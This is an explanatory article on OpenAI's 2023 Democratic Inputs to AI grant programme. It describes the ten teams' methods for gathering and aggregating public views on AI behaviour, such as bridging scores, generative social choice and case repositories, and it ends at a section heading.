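# OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants: why ten experiments in public input could not be compared

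## What was the Democratic Inputs to AI programme, and what did it ask of its grantees?

Democratic Inputs to AI was a grant programme that OpenAI's non-profit launched in May 2023. Ten teams received $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The teams' reports were due that October, and OpenAI published a summary of the work in January 2024.

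The rules in question cover fairly ordinary behaviour, such as how a chatbot answers by default when a user asks for a verdict on a politician or describes a worrying symptom. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people inside the companies currently choose most of these defaults.

The idea for the programme owed much to Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. Polis users write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that otherwise opposed groups both accept. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, the TIME reporter Perrigo describes a meeting in early May 2023 at which Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, asked Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, for help. Moats and Ganguly (2024) drew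 on interviews with some of the teams for their outside review, *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* They describe a hope that democratic methods might improve AI, and that language models might take over the slow work of moderating discussions and summarising what people had said.

### From many opinions to one result

Suppose a block of flats with 200 households needs rules for its courtyard. The residents' committee cannot consult everybody, so it picks 20 households. If the 20 match the building in the features that seem to matter, such as the split between owners and tenants, they form a representative sample. Finding out what these households want, by questionnaire, interview or vote, is called elicitation. If the households also meet, hear each other's reasons and have the chance to change their minds before they answer, the process includes deliberation.

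The committee's next step is aggregation, which means turning the views of twenty households into one result. Suppose 14 households own their flats and 6 rent, and each may back more than one proposal. Closing the courtyard at nine in the evening gets the support of 13 owners and 1 tenant, or 14 households. Closing it at eleven gets 8 owners and 4 tenants, or 12. If the committee counts households, nine o'clock wins. If it compares each proposal's support in the group that likes it least, eleven o'clock wins, with 57% (among owners) against 17% for nine o'clock (among tenants). The two rules pick different winners from the same preferences. Social choice theory studies such rules, which Bachmann and colleagues describe as ways of combining possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise.

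The output is whatever the committee hands over at the end. It could be a page of rules, a list of five opinions that together cover what the residents think, or a folder of past quarrels with a note on how each should have ended. All three could come from the same 20 households, and a caretaker would have to use each differently. With AI, the developer has the caretaker's role, which is a large one. In a talk recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, described the whole task as how to "elicit, aggregate and incorporate" the views of many people into the company's models.

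"Representative" also has a second, political meaning. Suppose wheelchair users live in just two of the courtyard's 200 households. A random draw of 20 households would miss both about four times in five and still be a good statistical sample. A committee that cared about ramps would invite those two households. Moats and Ganguly distinguish statistical representation from this political kind, which aims to include people whom technology companies have tended to overlook.

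### The terms of the call

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call for applications of 25 May, invited anyone to apply, with or without a background in AI or social science. Each team had to build a working prototype, try it on at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence. Reuters' *OpenAI offers $100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance* (2023) put the total fund at $1 million.

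Applications closed on 24 June, and OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 14 July, 14 weeks before the 20 October deadline. That is very little time to write software, recruit several hundred people, run the process and analyse the results. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation that won one of the grants, had held 15 consultations by 19 October. It published its findings as preliminary and planned further sessions.

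The minimum of 500 is a sensible size for a survey. If a team draws 500 people at random, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way. For a minority of 50 people within that sample, the margin grows to roughly 14 points. The formula behind these margins doesn't apply to a group that volunteered or came through a recruiting website.

OpenAI defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and finally decide on an outcome by a transparent procedure. Footnotes to the call left each part of this open:

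- On who should take part, the answer could vary with the question. A policy that affects a minority might need more members of that minority, and one about children might need teachers and psychologists.
- Deliberation could succeed by bringing people closer to consensus, by giving them a deeper understanding of views they still rejected, or both.
- For the decision itself OpenAI mentioned majority voting, elected representatives, a randomly selected jury, and liquid democracy, in which people either vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust.

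Two teams could therefore satisfy the definition with hardly a step in common.

The results were not binding, "at least for now" in OpenAI's words. Moats and Ganguly cite Marci Harris of the civic technology group PopVox, who argued that a process without binding force is by definition not democratic and amounts to market research. The objection has some force, since OpenAI's own definition of a democratic process requires participants to decide on an outcome, and here they could only recommend one. But a company that does not yet know which procedures work has good reason not to bind itself to the first ten it tries. OpenAI described the experiments as stepping stones and as a complement to government regulation. It also listed "participation washing", meaning consultation for show, among the dangers applicants should guard against.

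OpenAI had a clearer preference about what a process might look like than its loose definition suggests. Its call, which the blogger phain (2023) reproduced in English with a Japanese translation in *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか*, included a mock-up of a deliberation run by ChatGPT. In it, an imaginary participant disagrees with a statement that personalised AI assistants should avoid topics such as drug use. The chatbot places the participant among 236,031 people who favour individual choice, against 112,043 who want limits, and explains that the goal is a statement both groups can accept. After brainstorming, the participant proposes different standards for content aimed at children, and 95% agree. The mock-up is effectively Polis with a chatbot interface. Megill sat on the three-person advisory committee for applications, with the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Aviv Ovadya of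 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who works on democratic processes for technology companies.

### Questions and measures of success

Teams could pick one or more of eight policy questions or write their own. One question on the list was how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes. Another was whether and when it should give medical, financial or legal advice. A third was how varied the people in AI-generated pictures should be when a user asks for "a CEO" or "a nurse". OpenAI encouraged teams to choose questions that needed more than a yes or no answer.

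All eight questions concern the behaviour of models, a restriction OpenAI explained on the practical ground that such questions allow A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results on some measure. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in everything else, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. If a panel of citizens recommended that a chatbot name a source whenever it gives medical advice, engineers could build that version and test it on a random share of users. Nobody can test a proposal for sharing out the profits of AI this way, and OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction left out economic questions of that sort.

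OpenAI uses A/B tests in its ordinary work. When it explained a faulty model update of April 2025, it said it tries new versions on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and their patterns of use. Those measures show what users like in the moment, which may differ from what a group of citizens would want after an hour's discussion. An A/B test also compares two models. It could show how a team's policy performs in use, but it would be only indirect evidence about the process behind the policy, since a poor process can produce a good rule. OpenAI did not require grantees to run an A/B test.

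OpenAI wanted teams to measure the quality of their own methods. Evaluation was the first of eight factors for reviewing applications, and OpenAI suggested measures such as participant satisfaction, changes in polarisation and the ability to handle large numbers of participants. Applicants could choose other measures, and OpenAI encouraged them to invent new ones. It also said that the answers to the policy questions mattered less than progress in the processes.

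This was a reasonable choice for a first exploration, because no agreed measure of a good democratic process for AI existed and a compulsory one might have pushed every team towards the same design. But it let each team choose its own measure, and a satisfaction score from one experiment cannot be compared with a fall in polarisation from another. Some grantees recognised this problem. A speaker for one team told fellow grantees that September that the team wanted objective measures of policy quality, and asked anyone who had some to get in touch, according to the transcript of the programme's Demo Day, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023).

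### The ten teams

OpenAI's summary of 16 January 2024, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance found far more than ten qualified teams, and chose ten to give a range of backgrounds and approaches. The winning teams had members from 12 countries, including lawyers, journalists, peace-building specialists and machine-learning researchers. The projects differed partly because the committee wanted variety, which suits a search for ideas much better than a comparison of methods.

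In September 2023 the teams presented their prototypes to one another, to OpenAI staff and to researchers from universities and other AI laboratories. OpenAI also encouraged them to document their work on shared forms, the "process cards" and "run reports". The repository that OpenAI (2023) set up for the teams' code and reports lists these ten projects:

- Case Law for AI Policy (University of Washington) collected concrete situations, with judgments from experts and lay people on how an AI should respond to each.
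- Collective Dialogues for Democratic Policy Development (Remesh, a company with a platform for large online discussions) used AI to help draft policies that different groups could support.
- Deliberation at Scale (Common Ground, later Dembrane, in the Netherlands) put people into small video calls with an AI facilitator.
- Democratic Fine-Tuning (Meaning Alignment Institute) had a chatbot interview people about their values, and linked the values in a network that it named a moral graph.
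- Aligned (Energize AI) gathered guidelines for AI and rated them with an algorithm in the style of Community Notes, Twitter's system for attaching context to posts.
- Generative Social Choice (Harvard) condensed many free-text opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the participants.
- Inclusive.AI (University of Illinois) tested discussion and voting methods with groups that technology companies often neglect.
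- Making AI Transparent and Accountable (Rappler) compared focus groups under human and AI moderators, online and in person.
- Ubuntu-AI (University of Michigan) built a platform to pay African artists whose work helps to train AI.
- Bridging the Recursive Public (the Taiwanese civic network vTaiwan and the London policy institute Chatham House) alternated between online voting on statements and face-to-face meetings.

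Moats and Ganguly find the projects surprisingly alike and call almost all of them variations on Polis, in which people submit statements and vote on them, and a mathematical procedure finds the common ground. They attribute this to the call for proposals, which demanded scale and gave a worked example, although the teams they spoke to said that OpenAI did not steer them after paying out the grants. The description fits the Recursive Public, which used Polis itself, and Inclusive.AI, which adapted it. It seems too strong for the ten projects as a whole, since Ubuntu-AI dealt with artworks and payment, and the Washington team asked people to judge possible replies to particular cases.

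At the Demo Day, one grantee sorted the teams differently, into those working on cases, those working on who takes part, and those working on aggregation. On this view, several projects would be parts of one process rather than rival versions of it. The speaker placed their own team in the aggregation group and said it would gladly work with others on whom to represent and which cases to take up.

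Many of the grantees whom Moats and Ganguly contacted had the impression that OpenAI was not especially interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. OpenAI sounded more eager in its January summary, which announced a new "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for feeding public input into OpenAI's models and run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. The survey in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came out of that work. About 1,000 people ranked sample answers to difficult prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The public's input was still advisory, and after internal review the company accepted some of the proposals, postponed others and did not adopt the rest.

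## How did the teams that collected opinions turn them into policies or summaries?

Seven of the ten teams asked people how AI should behave and then had to condense many answers into something short. One team, Inclusive.AI, did this mainly to compare voting methods. The other six used quite different methods to condense the answers, but all of them used software, usually a language model, for part of the work.

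Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, distinguish four uses of language models in such projects: summarising what people wrote, aggregating it, predicting how people would judge proposals they have not seen, and facilitating a discussion. These uses carry different risks. People can still make their points if a chatbot moderator asks a dull question, but they may never find out that a model has mispredicted their votes.

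### Looking for what every group accepts

Collective Dialogues, the project of the company Remesh, had the most complete route from a question to a policy. The team ran it three times with members of the US public, on medical advice, on wars and conflicts, and on vaccines. Each run took about two weeks. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe five steps:

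1. A few hundred people join an online dialogue. They read background material, answer open questions in writing and vote on each other's answers.
2. Software picks out the answers that have support in every demographic group. GPT-4 turns them into draft clauses, and the facilitators choose which clauses make up the first policy.
3. Experts comment on the draft, and the facilitators revise it.
4. A few hundred new people read the revised policy, say what worries them and give reasons for and against it. The facilitators revise again. They also collect the most widely shared reasons on both sides in a "citizens' statement".
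5. About 1,000 further people read the policy and the citizens' statement, then vote on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

The final vote comes after the last revision, so a clause that gets relatively low support stays in the policy, with its percentage printed next to it.

Participants in the dialogues don't reply directly to one another. They type an answer, mark whether they agree with other people's answers, and then pick the one they prefer from pairs of answers. In a live session everybody does this at once, and a few minutes later each person sees what share of the group agreed with them and a selection of representative answers. The moderator can change the next question in response. In an asynchronous session people take part when it suits them and vote on earlier participants' answers, but they don't see the group's results.

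A dialogue with 250 people produces about 250 answers to each question. If everyone voted on every answer, one question would take 62,500 votes, and no participant will read 250 answers. A whole run collected nearly 100,000 votes on around 5,000 answers, or roughly 20 votes per answer.

Remesh fills in missing votes with what Konya and colleagues call elicitation inference, which combines a language model with a latent factor model. The latent factor model gives every participant and every answer a position on a few hidden scales, choosing the positions that best reproduce the votes people cast, and then uses those positions to predict the missing votes. If Maria has agreed with most of the answers that Tom agreed with, the model will predict that she agrees with the next one he agrees with. The language model adds information from the wording, which presumably helps most with answers that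 few people have seen. The agreement figures from the first dialogue, which determine what goes to GPT-4, are therefore mostly predictions, although the votes on the finished policy are all cast by participants.

To choose among the answers, the team gives each a bridging score. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of group $j$ that agrees with answer $i$, and there are $N$ groups, the score is

$$b_i = \min(a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots, a_{iN})$$

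This is the rule that favoured eleven o'clock in the courtyard: an answer is only as good as its standing in the group that likes it least. Konya and colleagues print a screen of results from the vaccine run, in which 273 people said how an AI should respond when medical experts disagree. All three answers below had 55% agreement overall. (The CDC is the US public health agency.)

| Answer, shortened | Under 34 | 33–54 | 55+ | Religious | Not religious | Men | Women | Lowest |
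|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC | 46 | 56 | 63 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| State that there is a debate and set out the arguments | 55 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 51 | 56 | 55 | 51 |
| Steer clear of the topic and leave it to professionals | 55 | 52 | 57 | 53 | 57 | 59 | 51 | 51 |

Counting total support does not separate these answers, but the bridging score ranks the CDC answer last because younger people liked it less. It also ranks "set out the arguments" equally with "steer clear of the topic", though no assistant can do both. The score identifies answers that no group strongly rejects, so someone still has to check that they are compatible. These answers come from the middle of a long list, and the pipeline took only the top. The score is also noisy. Only 82 of the participants were under 34, so even with complete votes from a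 random sample, their 46% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Taking the lowest of many such figures tends to pick out a group whose figure is low by chance.

Konya and colleagues point out themselves that the minimum ignores the size of groups and lets the least agreeable one dominate. They propose a more flexible score, a weighted average of the groups' agreement in which group $j$ has the weight

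$$w_{ij} = e^{\alpha (b_i - a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}$$

Here $s_j$ is the group's share of the population, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that somebody must choose. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the score is an ordinary headcount. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends more on the group that agrees least.

In the courtyard example, nine o'clock won under a headcount and eleven o'clock won under the minimum rule. The result also varies among the settings in between. If each group counts by the square root of its size ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1/2$), nine o'clock still leads, by 63% to 61%. If the two groups count equally ($\alpha = \beta = 0$), eleven o'clock leads by 62% to 55%. The team used the minimum rule in all its experiments but considers the right choice an open question.

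GPT-4 then drafts the clauses in two stages. It first summarises the answers with the highest bridging scores, then writes policy clauses from that summary, the answers and two example clauses written by the team. One example calls for accurate, well-sourced information, and the other for helping users engage with politics without steering them towards a view. These examples may be one reason the finished policies focus so much on sources and balance, although many participants also asked for sources.

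Next, the software finds the public answer that best supports each clause. GPT-4 estimates how strongly the answer implies the clause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies this by the answer's bridging score to get a "justification score". In the team's example, a clause requiring links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The answer behind it asked for reputable sources when a user clearly intends to make a health decision, and also wanted the AI to recommend seeing a professional. GPT-4 dropped the condition about the user's intent and added the requirements for links and peer-reviewed studies, but still put the implication at 0.8.

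The pipeline typically generates 30 to 40 clauses, and the facilitators then choose 7 to 15 that are varied, coherent and well justified. The facilitators also found the experts through their personal networks. A doctor who saw the draft on medical advice objected that it didn't define "trusted sources" and suggested a ranking. The final policy has a clause with that ranking, from the guidelines of medical societies at the top to doctors' opinions at the bottom.

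Konya and colleagues list the facilitators' influence among the weaknesses of the process. Facilitators choose the educational material, the questions, the edits and the arguments in the citizens' statement. The team ran each issue only once, so there is no evidence of how differently two sets of facilitators would handle the same dialogue. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), members of this team and the University of Washington team described a clearer division of labour, in which the public sets the objectives and experts work out the rules that would make a model meet them.

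### A statement for every fifth of the public

Bridging looks for overlap between groups, whereas Generative Social Choice, the Harvard project, tries to give each body of opinion its fair share of a short list of statements. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users and reduced the written answers to five statements, each meant to represent 20 people.

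The participants also rated six sample statements, which GPT-4 had written without seeing anyone's answers. The ratings ran from 0 (the statement captures my full opinion "not at all") to 4 ("perfectly"). The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the participants is as high as possible.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set those people aside.
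3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

For this, the algorithm has to know how each participant would rate any possible statement and find the best statement among all those that anyone could write. A survey can't do either, so the algorithm uses GPT-4 for both.

To predict how a participant would rate a new statement, the team gives GPT-4 the participant's written answers, then the six sample statements with that person's ratings and explanations, and finally the new statement. GPT-4 assigns a probability to each possible rating as the next word, and the team averages the ratings, weighted by those probabilities. If 3 and 4 each have a probability of 50%, the predicted rating is 3.5.

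Fish and colleagues tested this by hiding one of the six known ratings and predicting it from the other five, 600 times. The predictions were typically within one step of the actual rating and tended towards the middle of the scale. This tendency does little harm because the algorithm uses only the order of the ratings. A one-step error can do more harm because it can put a person in the wrong group.

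Writing the statements was harder. With a single prompt, the results changed with the order of the participants and the wording of the request, and statements for large groups came out "milquetoast". The team therefore generates several candidate statements in each round. It prompts GPT-4 with the opinions of all the remaining participants, of five chosen at random, and of clusters whose views resemble those of one randomly chosen participant. It then uses the predicted ratings to choose a statement.

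In a comparison on random sets of 40 participants, the clusters gave the most reliable statements but produced the best one only about a third of the time, so the other prompts were worth keeping. This comparison again rated statements using GPT-4's predictions, because the 100 participants never saw the statements written for them.

Fish and colleagues define what makes a slate fair by a condition they call balanced justified representation. Suppose there are $n$ people and a slate $W$ of $k$ statements, and $u_i(\alpha)$ is person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$. The slate meets the condition if there is a way $\omega$ of assigning people to its statements, with $n/k$ people for each (rounded up or down), such that no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ satisfy all of the following:

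- $|S| \ge n/k$
- $u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta$ for every $i$ in $S$
- $u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta$ for every $i$ in $S$

In words, a group has a justified complaint if it is large enough to deserve a statement, if there is a possible statement $\alpha$ that all its members rate at $\theta$ or higher, and if every member ended up with a statement they rate below $\theta$. A slate is fair if no such group exists. This condition is demanding because $\alpha$ can be a statement that nobody has written yet.

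Take four people and a slate of two, so that each statement stands for two people:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ask before storing anything | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Delete stored data after a month | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C. Never bend the facts to please a user | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| D. Explain the settings clearly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and B have the highest average ratings, but a slate of those two would be unfair to Carla and Dov, who make up half of the group. Both rate C at 3 or more, and neither rates A or B above 2. The algorithm first compares each statement's second-highest rating. It picks A, whose second-highest rating of 4 is the best, and sets Ana and Ben aside. For Carla and Dov it picks C, which both rate at least 3. The slate of A and C leaves no justified complaint, because Ana, Ben and Dov each have a statement they rate 4, and Carla alone is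 too small a group. Choosing the statement with the highest minimum rating would have produced D, which everyone finds acceptable but nobody likes much.

"Balanced" refers to the equal shares, which an older condition, justified representation, doesn't require. Fish and colleagues show why equal shares matter using an example with three people and a slate of three statements. Two people approve of $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, and the third approves of $\beta$ and $\beta'$. The older condition accepts a slate of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\beta'$ because everyone approves of something on it, although one person's opinion fills two thirds of it. If each statement can represent only one person, one of the first two people is left with $\beta$ or $\beta'$ and can object that they wanted $\alpha'$. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), extends the balanced condition to statements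 that take up different amounts of space on the slate.

The proof that the algorithm always produces a fair slate starts with any group large enough to deserve a statement, and any statement that all its members rate at $\theta$ or better. When the algorithm begins the round in which it first sets aside a member of the group, the whole group is still there, so their statement is available and at least $n/k$ people rate it $\theta$ or higher. The algorithm picks the statement with the best rating at that rank, so everyone it sets aside in that round, including the group's member, rates the chosen statement at $\theta$ or better, which makes the slate fair to the group.

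*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. That description is fair for the algorithm, but the proof doesn't cover the slate that the team produced. The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and finds the best possible statement in every round. GPT-4's predictions were only approximately right, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how close its statements came to the best ones.

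The method is also hard to scale because the model has to read something about everyone it writes for. The full answers of 100 people were already too long for the version of GPT-4 the team used, so the model worked from condensed versions. For larger populations, Fish and colleagues prove that if people's preferences have some structure, random samples are enough and their size doesn't have to grow with the population. The sample needed does grow with the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate. For five statements, opinions that vary along three dimensions and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, their formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant they don't specify. This is a worst-case figure and smaller samples may work well in practice, but the guarantee is of little use to a survey of 500 people.

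Four of the five statements on the final slate are about privacy or users' control over their data. Proportionality requires this when most people share a concern, and 72 of the 100 participants had raised one of those topics. A list of themes would better show the range of opinion. For instance, 35 participants worried that a chatbot's information could lead directly to harm, but none of the five statements is mainly about that.

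### Learning the camps from the votes

Collective Dialogues fixed its groups in advance, by age, religion, party and so on. Two other teams let the votes show who thinks alike.

Aligned, by Energize AI, was a public platform on which people rated guidelines for AI. Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned*, call it a "constitutional committee", and its first tests produced a constitution of 30 guidelines. The scoring follows Community Notes, in which users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Each user rates only a few notes, so here too a model has to work from a table that is mostly empty. The explainer *Community Notes by X* describes that model as a sum of four terms. For user $u$ and guideline $g$, the predicted rating in Energize AI's adaptation is

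$$\hat{r}_{ug} = \mu + i_u + i_g + f_u \cdot f_g$$

The first term, $\mu$, is a baseline for all ratings. The term $i_u$ is high for users who rate everything highly, and $i_g$ is high for guidelines that everyone rates highly. The last term multiplies the user's position on a hidden scale of opinion by the guideline's position on the same scale, so it is positive when both are on the same side. The software fits all of these numbers to the ratings, without using anyone's age or party. In Community Notes, the score that counts is the equivalent of $i_g$, the popularity that remains after accounting for shared leanings.

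Suppose 80 users sit at −1 on the hidden scale and 20 sit at +1, the baseline is 0.5, and nobody gives unusually generous ratings. All of the 80 like guideline X and none of the 20 do, so its average rating is 0.8. Guideline Y averages 0.7 in both camps. X ranks higher on a simple average. In the model, leaning accounts entirely for X's ratings relative to the baseline ($f_g = -0.5$), which leaves X with $i_g = 0$. Y has no lean and gets $i_g = 0.2$, so it ranks higher. The result is similar to the bridging score, but the camps come from the raters themselves. If nobody from some part of the public rates the guidelines, the model has no camp for them, and a guideline they would all reject can still score well.

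In the Recursive Public project, vTaiwan, Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute collected statements and votes on Polis. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, use "recursion" to mean that the output of one discussion becomes the input of the next. In their pilot, an international group first proposed priorities for governing AI. More contentious questions, such as whether an AI's answers on women's rights or LGBTQ rights should depend on the country, could then move to a "deep dive". Only the Taiwanese track included a meeting in person. About 40 people attended, and 36 more participants joined the online discussion afterwards. The team wanted a much longer period to see how one round feeds another, so the pilot hardly tested recursion.

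Polis groups people by how they vote, which worked less well on the open question about priorities because the votes did not separate people into very distinct camps. The team therefore added Talk to the City, a tool that groups ideas instead of people. It uses a language model to extract arguments from the statements, then groups arguments with similar meanings.

Before drawing the map, the team removed statements with five or fewer votes and those on which fewer than 75% of voters gave the same answer, leaving 250 of the 389 statements. An analyst then interpreted nine clusters by hand, with the warning that other analysts might have read them differently. Devine and colleagues describe some clusters, such as geopolitics, as more divisive than others, but the filter had already removed the statements on which people disagreed most.

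The team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the deep dive among 327 young people. Claude sorted the statements into three themes and gave vote totals for each: 281 in favour and 86 against for universal principles, 255 and 104 for adapting to local culture, and 186 and 13 for careful regulation. These totals can't be sums of the votes, because 144 people agreed and 106 disagreed with the single statement that AI tools should reflect the traditions of very religious countries, and no theme's total shows that many disagreements. Devine and colleagues found that Claude's summary matched their own analysts' summary well. That may be true of the themes, but a decision-maker should not rely on the numbers.

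### Moderators, human and artificial

Deliberation at Scale, by the Dutch team Common Ground, focused on the conversation itself. Lazar and Manuali describe video calls of three or four people in which a language model started the discussion, moderated it and kept it on topic. Participants could answer each other directly, which a Remesh dialogue doesn't allow. Such calls also produce many separate conversations that someone has to combine. The team was wary of using a single procedure for everyone. Moats and Ganguly quote its report: "We might need different tools for different situations".

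Rappler built a chat room called aiDialogue, in which ChatGPT played "Rai", the moderator of a focus group. Rai collected participants' views, asked follow-up questions, summed up the discussion and suggested rules for AI. According to Lazar and Manuali, the participants then voted on each rule. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, transcribed the discussions led by human moderators.

Rappler reported that some of Whisper's mistakes in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon substantially changed a speaker's meaning. Such errors are hard to catch because every later step builds on the transcript. The consultations produced at least 95 initial policy ideas. The team found that language models had trouble turning such material into enforceable rules, and concluded that the process needed human experts. Collective Dialogues had included experts from the start.

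### The results on the page

The Collective Dialogues policies are lists of clauses, with 11 on medical advice, 12 on vaccines and 15 on wars and conflicts. Each clause has a short instruction and a percentage, and nearly all have a title. For example, the clause titled "Avoid implying fatal outcomes" begins "Do not diagnose fatal conditions or suggest a user may be dying", then makes an exception for emergencies.

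Aligned's constitution is also a list of instructions. The Recursive Public produced a coloured map of ideas, with the analyst's notes and a selection of statements and their votes. One statement, "We need less discussion on how to moralise AI" (42 agreed, 4 disagreed), appears under the label "Pragmatism and action in democratisation", which is broader than the statement itself.

Each Harvard statement consists of a rule, a reason and an example. The rule in the fourth is "to avoid providing false or misleading information", and the vaccine policy has a very similar clause. The vaccine clause lists things to avoid, including drug advertisements and laymen's opinions, so a developer could more or less follow it as written. The Harvard statement is one of five that all begin "The most important rule for chatbot personalization is", so a developer applying all five would first have to decide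 what to do when two of them conflict.

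## How did the teams that collected cases, values or artists' designs work?

A developer who has a clear rule still has to decide how it applies to a particular request. The University of Washington team collected situations that raise this question. In the talk that OpenAI recorded in 2024, team member Kevin Feng gave the example of a rule that a chatbot should consider both sides of controversial political issues. A voter might ask the chatbot to compare the Green Party's climate policy with those of the New Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives, which would involve four Canadian parties rather than two sides.

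### The guest who won't leave

Case Law for AI Policy, the Washington project, borrows from common law, in which courts decide a new dispute partly by comparing it with earlier ones. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps. The team collects "seed" cases, asks experts what matters in them, has a language model write variants, and asks the public how an AI should respond to each. For the first subject, legal advice, the team gathered 33 seed cases from Reddit's r/legaladvice forum and from case studies and case law that an attorney on the team knew.

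The University of Washington team's website includes a case in which the user let a man stay in their apartment as a favour, and now he won't leave. The man has no job, his daughter is there too, and he hit the user when asked for money he owed. The user's lease allows guests to stay for 72 hours, and he has been there much longer. The user is considering a lawyer but is also looking for something cheaper, and asks, "What's the best thing to do?"

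In August 2023 the team discussed such cases with 20 legal experts, most of them attorneys, in small online workshops. Each expert picked two to four cases, marked which kinds of reply would be appropriate, and noted what the decision depended on. The group then compared notes for about half an hour. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, sorted the results into 25 "dimensions", meaning features of a situation that can change which reply is appropriate. They include the user's location, how much is at stake and whether important facts are missing. (A poster by Feng and colleagues counts 28, presumably because the team grouped the remarks differently.)

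The existence of a contract is another dimension. Here are three versions of the guest's case, made up for illustration, in which only the agreement between the two people changes:

- They never agreed on any payment, and the money he owes is a personal loan.
- He promised to pay $300 a month, and the money he owes is rent.
- He signed a six-month sublease.

In many US states, someone who rents a room has a tenant's rights, and a host who simply changes the locks breaks the law. Advice to change the locks might be acceptable in the first version, depending on the state, but it would be bad in the third. In the second, an AI would need to ask more questions before giving useful advice about locks.

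The 72-hour limit is also part of the user's own lease, so the user is probably the one breaking it, and complaining to the landlord could backfire. Several experts warned that the law doesn't protect a conversation with a chatbot the way it protects one with an attorney. If the user types that a guest has overstayed by weeks, an opponent in court might obtain that written admission.

### Variants and judgments

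The team had GPT-4 write the variants for the repository from a prompt containing a case, a dimension and the number of versions wanted. Feng and colleagues print three variants of a case about a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The dimension is what the company's advertisers do. They collect no data in the first variant, collect data and keep it to themselves in the second, and share it with the company in the third.

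GPT-4 also changed the owner's legal sophistication, which is itself one of the 25 dimensions. In the seed case, the owner asks only what the company's legal strategy should include. In all three variants, the owner asks specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and users' consent, and so already knows which areas of law matter. People's judgments on the three variants can still be compared with one another, but a difference between their judgments on a variant and on the seed case could come from either change. The team planned to let members of the public edit the variants, mainly to catch nonsensical details, but they could easily miss a subtle shift like this one.

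To judge a case, a member of the public reads it with five possible replies: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer that cites relevant laws, and a follow-up question. They rate each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same thing. Rating the two harms separately lets people show that they would trust themselves with a frank answer but worry about others. The case and its judgments can then serve as a precedent.

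The team had not yet piloted this step when it made its poster, and the workshops suggest that agreement may be hard to reach. Of seven types of reply, most experts preferred legal information without opinion, few chose to recommend actions, and none chose the content warning. Explaining how eviction works counts as information, while telling the user that this guest is legally a tenant, or that the user would win in court, counts as opinion. So when the user asks for the best thing to do, they are asking for what most of the experts didn't want an AI to provide. Experts who used AI more were more open to tailored answers, though with only 20 participants this is weak evidence. Cheong and colleagues report limited consensus on how an AI should respond, so the list of dimensions is a firmer result than any judgment about a particular reply.

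Many of the experts saw promise in an AI that asks follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Chatbots have since become much more willing to give legal advice, according to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), which covers 23 models released since 2023. But attorneys who reviewed a sample of the study's conversations found that chatbots sometimes failed to ask for relevant facts. In the guest's case, a chatbot that didn't ask might never learn about the sublease.

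*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes how to use precedents to decide a new case. A person or a language model finds past cases that may be relevant, selects those that apply, and uses them to reach a judgment. Selection is the difficult part. For example, the first and third versions of the guest's case have almost the same wording, so a search for similar text would probably return both. Someone who knows that contracts matter would check for a sublease before choosing between them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has begun working with the Washington team, suggests that a model might extrapolate along such shared dimensions. The alternative is to rely on the model's understanding of an abstract principle, but it is hard to predict how a model will apply one.

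### From a slogan to a values card

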